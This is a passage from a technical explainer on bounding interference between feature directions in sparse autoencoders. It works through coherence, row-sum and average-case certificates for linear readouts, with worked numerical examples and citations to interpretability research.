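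This nearest-neighbour average implies that the coherence is at least 0.33, so the coherence bound for 100 active features is at least 33. It gives little information about row sums. The row sum for random directions of these sizes is about 7.2, and raising the largest overlap in a row from 0.09 to 0.33 adds only 0.24. The row sum depends more on the other 99 overlaps, which a nearest-neighbour average does not measure.

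In the earlier example, one near-duplicate pair has an overlap of 0.9. At k = 32, this pair raises the coherence bound from 3.1 to 28.8 for every readout, but it changes only two row sums. Those rise from 1.87 to about 2.7, because 0.9 replaces one overlap of about 0.05 in each.

### Limiting total activity instead of the number of features

The worst input gives every active feature its maximum value. Many real inputs have a few strong features and a long tail of weak ones, and a bound on the sum of absolute values takes advantage of this. If the absolute values add up to at most s, then

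|Σ xⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩| ≤ μ Σ |xⱼ| ≤ μs,

however many features are active. If no single value exceeds 1 and s is a whole number, the exact worst case is the row sum Rᵢ(s), because the worst input spends its total on the s largest overlaps. So s simply takes the place of k. In the running example, cumulative coherence certifies a total activity of 6 at a tolerance of 0.5.

Suppose the strongest feature has the value 1 and each later one is at most 0.8 times as strong as the one before. The values then add up to less than 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so even the plain coherence bound gives 5 × 0.098 = 0.49, whether 32 features are active or 320. Vompa reports that feature values in the language model Qwen3-4B decay strongly, with a few extreme outliers, while those in a vision model are flatter.

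The guarantee is less useful for weak features. In this example, the fifth-strongest feature has a value of about 0.41, smaller than the tolerated error, so interference alone could produce its reading. Reading it reliably would require a smaller tolerance, which would shrink the permitted total in proportion.

The proof must assume that total activity stays below s. A monitor can check this on each input by running the autoencoder, adding up its values, and flagging any input that exceeds the limit. Training can also reduce the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a penalty on this total to autoencoders that already fix the number of active features, in order to make features reproducible. In GPT-2, two training runs had 6.4 percent of the 50 most important features in common without the penalty and 94.9 percent with it. The penalty works because rebuilding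 the same activations takes a larger total with several partly aligned features, whose other components cancel, than with one well-aligned feature.

### Handling strong pairs separately

When a few large overlaps push the worst error above the tolerance, a proof can split the inputs into cases according to whether those features are active. Suppose a feature in the running example has one neighbour with an overlap of 0.33, the average Jin and colleagues measured, and 6 features may be active. The worst error is then about 0.66. If the neighbour is inactive, the worst error is 0.39, which is within the tolerance, so only the case with the neighbour active needs further work.

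In a proof about average performance, that case may hardly matter. Gross explained to Filan that such a proof bounds the worst result within each case and then weights the cases by how often they occur. The same proof strategy works with different weights, such as ones that stress a rare but dangerous case, although the bound may get much worse.

Splitting does not help when there are many moderate overlaps. To keep the error within 0.5 with 32 active features, the proof would have to treat every overlap above 0.5/32 = 1/64 separately. With random directions, about 20,800 of the 65,535 overlaps in each row exceed 1/64.

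For the remaining case, a better readout can cancel the neighbour's contribution. If two directions have an overlap of c, the vector

b₁ = (a₁ − c·a₂)/(1 − c²)

has an inner product of 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. Its length is 1/√(1 − c²), and it magnifies all other interference by that factor. For c = 0.33 the factor is 1.06, so the worst error with 6 active features falls from 0.66 to about 0.41, and the split is no longer necessary. For a near-duplicate pair with c = 0.9 the factor is 2.3. The worst error is then about 0.89, and the readout stays within the tolerance only up to 3 active features. It also magnifies whatever part of the activations the dictionary fails to explain.

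### Grouping related features

The same correction works for a group of more than two features if their directions are linearly independent. Each readout is then unaffected by the other features in its group, so the proof has to bound only the interference from features outside the group. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) encourages this kind of separation during training. Its dictionary has top-level features with more specific ones beneath them, and a penalty pushes the encoder vector of each top-level feature to be perpendicular to the decoder vectors of the other top-level features. The penalty does not guarantee that these vectors end up perpendicular, so a proof would still have to compute the remaining overlaps.

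Groups can also restrict which active sets the proof must cover. In a dictionary with 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs, where the child feature tends to be active only when the parent is. One chain of pairs runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. If related features are active together, 32 active features may belong to only a few families.

Suppose that the features in the running example form groups of four, and that the active ones always lie in at most eight groups. The exact worst case for each readout is then the sum of the eight largest group totals, where a group's total is the sum of its features' absolute overlaps with that readout. With random directions this gives about 1.05, compared with 1.87 for 32 features chosen freely, because the features with the largest overlaps seldom share a group.

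This gain shrinks when the directions within a group are similar. If they were identical, each group would contain four equal overlaps and the bound would return to about 1.87. Since related features in trained dictionaries tend to lie close together, the actual gain could be well below the gain for random directions. The proof also has to assume the limit of eight groups or check it on each input.

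### Excluding combinations that cannot occur

Some features exclude one another by definition. For example, no input should activate both a feature meaning that the current word is "cat" and one meaning that it is "dog". When the features fall into separate lists with at most one active in each, the proof can take the largest overlap from each list and add up the k largest of those. With an arbitrary collection of forbidden pairs, finding the worst permitted set is NP-hard, because it includes as a special case the problem of finding k points in a graph with no edges between them. In that case, a proof can ignore some of the exclusions and accept a looser bound.

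For random directions, exclusion barely tightens the bound. If the running example had 1,024 such lists of 64 features each, the 32 largest overlaps in a row would usually come from 32 different lists. Exclusion helps when the large overlaps are between features that cannot be active together. Training may favor this arrangement, because those overlaps cause no interference.

Searching data is not enough to justify the premise that two features never occur together. Features that never do so in a billion words may still do so in later text, and a uniform guarantee should cover unusual inputs such as "Christmas in July". The rule that the current word can't be both "cat" and "dog" follows from what those features mean, but the proof must also show that the network's features obey it, because a learned feature for "cat" may respond weakly to "dog".

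### Training for lower overlap

Jin and colleagues compared several ways of reducing overlap while training an autoencoder. All the dictionaries had 65,536 features, 100 of them active.

| Training method | Average cosine similarity to the nearest direction |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries of increasing size) | 0.19 |
| Penalty on similar directions | 0.10 |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 0.10 |

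The researchers' own method penalises each feature and its nearest neighbour according to how similar their directions are and how strongly they activate across a batch of inputs. It reconstructed the activations as well as the standard autoencoder did until the researchers doubled the penalty, taking it above the level they recommend.

Such penalties are usually computed on a sample of the pairs to save time. Jin and colleagues shuffled the features into blocks of 8,192 and looked for neighbours only within each block, on every fifth training step. This is enough for training because a similar pair will eventually land in the same block. A certificate requires checking every pair of features in the finished dictionary, which takes seconds.

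An autoencoder whose feature directions overlap less still describes the same network. If the network's own features overlap, this autoencoder may capture less of the activations. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, therefore changed the network as well. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features, 20 of them active at a time, and penalized the squared overlaps between feature directions. They then froze those directions, inserted the autoencoder into Gemma-2-2B so that all the information passed through it, and fine-tuned the model around it.

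Accuracy on school-level mathematics problems did not differ significantly between penalty levels. The researchers also replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another in 3,960 examples. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2 percent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 percent of the time with the strongest penalty, which suggests that the penalty made the features interfere less with each other.

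Miller and colleagues' theory relates the average disturbance to the mean squared overlap. For any given dictionary, if the active set is random and the values are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared error of a reading is about kσ² times the mean squared overlap. The trace-and-rank argument behind the Welch bound also limits how far training can reduce the mean squared overlap. For values of 1 or −1 and k = 32, the root-mean-square error cannot fall below 0.086, and random directions already achieve 0.088.

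The worst case has more room for improvement, since mutually unbiased bases reduce it from 1.87 to 0.5. For a certificate, it would be better to penalise the row sum, which is the total of the k largest overlaps for each readout, because a penalty on the average squared overlap or on the nearest neighbour does not target the worst case directly. In the running example, training cannot reduce the row sum much below 0.5, because the limit on linear readouts still applies.

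### Covering most inputs

The last repair does not cover every active set but, unlike Vompa's theorem, can still start from a given dictionary. Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank (2011) took this approach in *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* because real measurement matrices do not always come from a random process. They replaced the restricted isometry property with the ordinary coherence and the average coherence, both easy to compute. The average coherence is the largest absolute value, over all features, of a feature's average signed overlap with the others. If it is small, positive and negative overlaps nearly cancel in a random active set, even when all the feature values are positive.

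*Two are better than one* (2011) describes a guarantee based on average coherence that holds for most active sets and arbitrary nonzero values. Earlier results for most active sets assumed that the values had random signs. The guarantee applies to a method that computes each feature's linear reading once and compares it with a threshold, and it can allow many more active features than a worst-case guarantee. *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (2009) studies a nonlinear method that recovers several signals with the same active set. For tight frames whose coherence is of order 1/√d, it proves that recovery usually succeeds with k proportional to d, whereas worst-case coherence arguments guarantee recovery only up to k of about √d.

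A short calculation gives a certificate of this kind for linear readings. Let each feature be either on or off, and draw the active set uniformly from all sets of k features. For a feature i and a positive number λ, let Mᵢ be the average of exp(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) over all other features j.

1. For a given active set, exp(λ × interference) is the product of exp(λ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩) over the active features.
2. By Maclaurin's inequality, the average of such products over all sets of k features is at most Mᵢᵏ.
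3. By Markov's inequality, the interference then reaches ε on at most a fraction exp(−λε)·Mᵢᵏ of the active sets.
4. Repeating the calculation with −λ covers negative interference. Adding the results for all features bounds the fraction of active sets on which any reading fails.

For the random directions in the running example, λ = 64 is a good choice. Each Mᵢ is then about 1.65, and its 32nd power is about e¹⁶. Since exp(−λε) is e⁻³², each feature contributes about 2e⁻¹⁶ to the bound, and the 65,536 features together contribute about 0.015. So at least 98.5 percent of all sets of 32 active features keep every reading within 0.5.

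The figure is the same as in Vompa's theorem, but here the dictionary is fixed and the active set is random, so the result is a certificate for these particular weights. Besides the table of overlaps, the certificate requires about nine billion exponentials, far fewer than the multiplications needed to compute the table. With 16 active features and λ = 128, the fraction of failing sets falls to about 2 in a billion. The method gives a useful bound up to about 43 active features.

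A near-duplicate pair would ruin this calculation, because exp(64 × 0.9) is about 10²⁵. To avoid this, we can count every set that contains either member of the pair as a failure, and leave the partner out of the average when bounding the rest. A random set of 32 has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing either member, so the total rises from 1.5 to 1.6 percent. Ten such pairs would add about one percentage point, so this works for a few bad pairs but not when every feature has a near-duplicate.

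The weak point is the assumption that all active sets are equally likely. Real text activates related features together, and the combinations that occur are such a small fraction of the possible ones that all of them could lie in the failing 1.5 percent. To account for this, a proof needs information about the real distribution. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average squared error of a linear readout in terms of the weights and the covariance of the feature values (how they vary together). When the values and errors average zero, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the fraction of inputs on which a reading is off by 0.5 or more is at most four times its average squared error. For random directions and 32 independent values of 1 or −1, this gives about 3 percent per reading. This bound is loose, but it does not assume that all active sets are equally likely.

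Testing gives a tighter result without a formula. If 3,000 independent inputs from the distribution of interest produce no failure, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs from that distribution fail. The result does not apply to inputs from another distribution or inputs an attacker has chosen.
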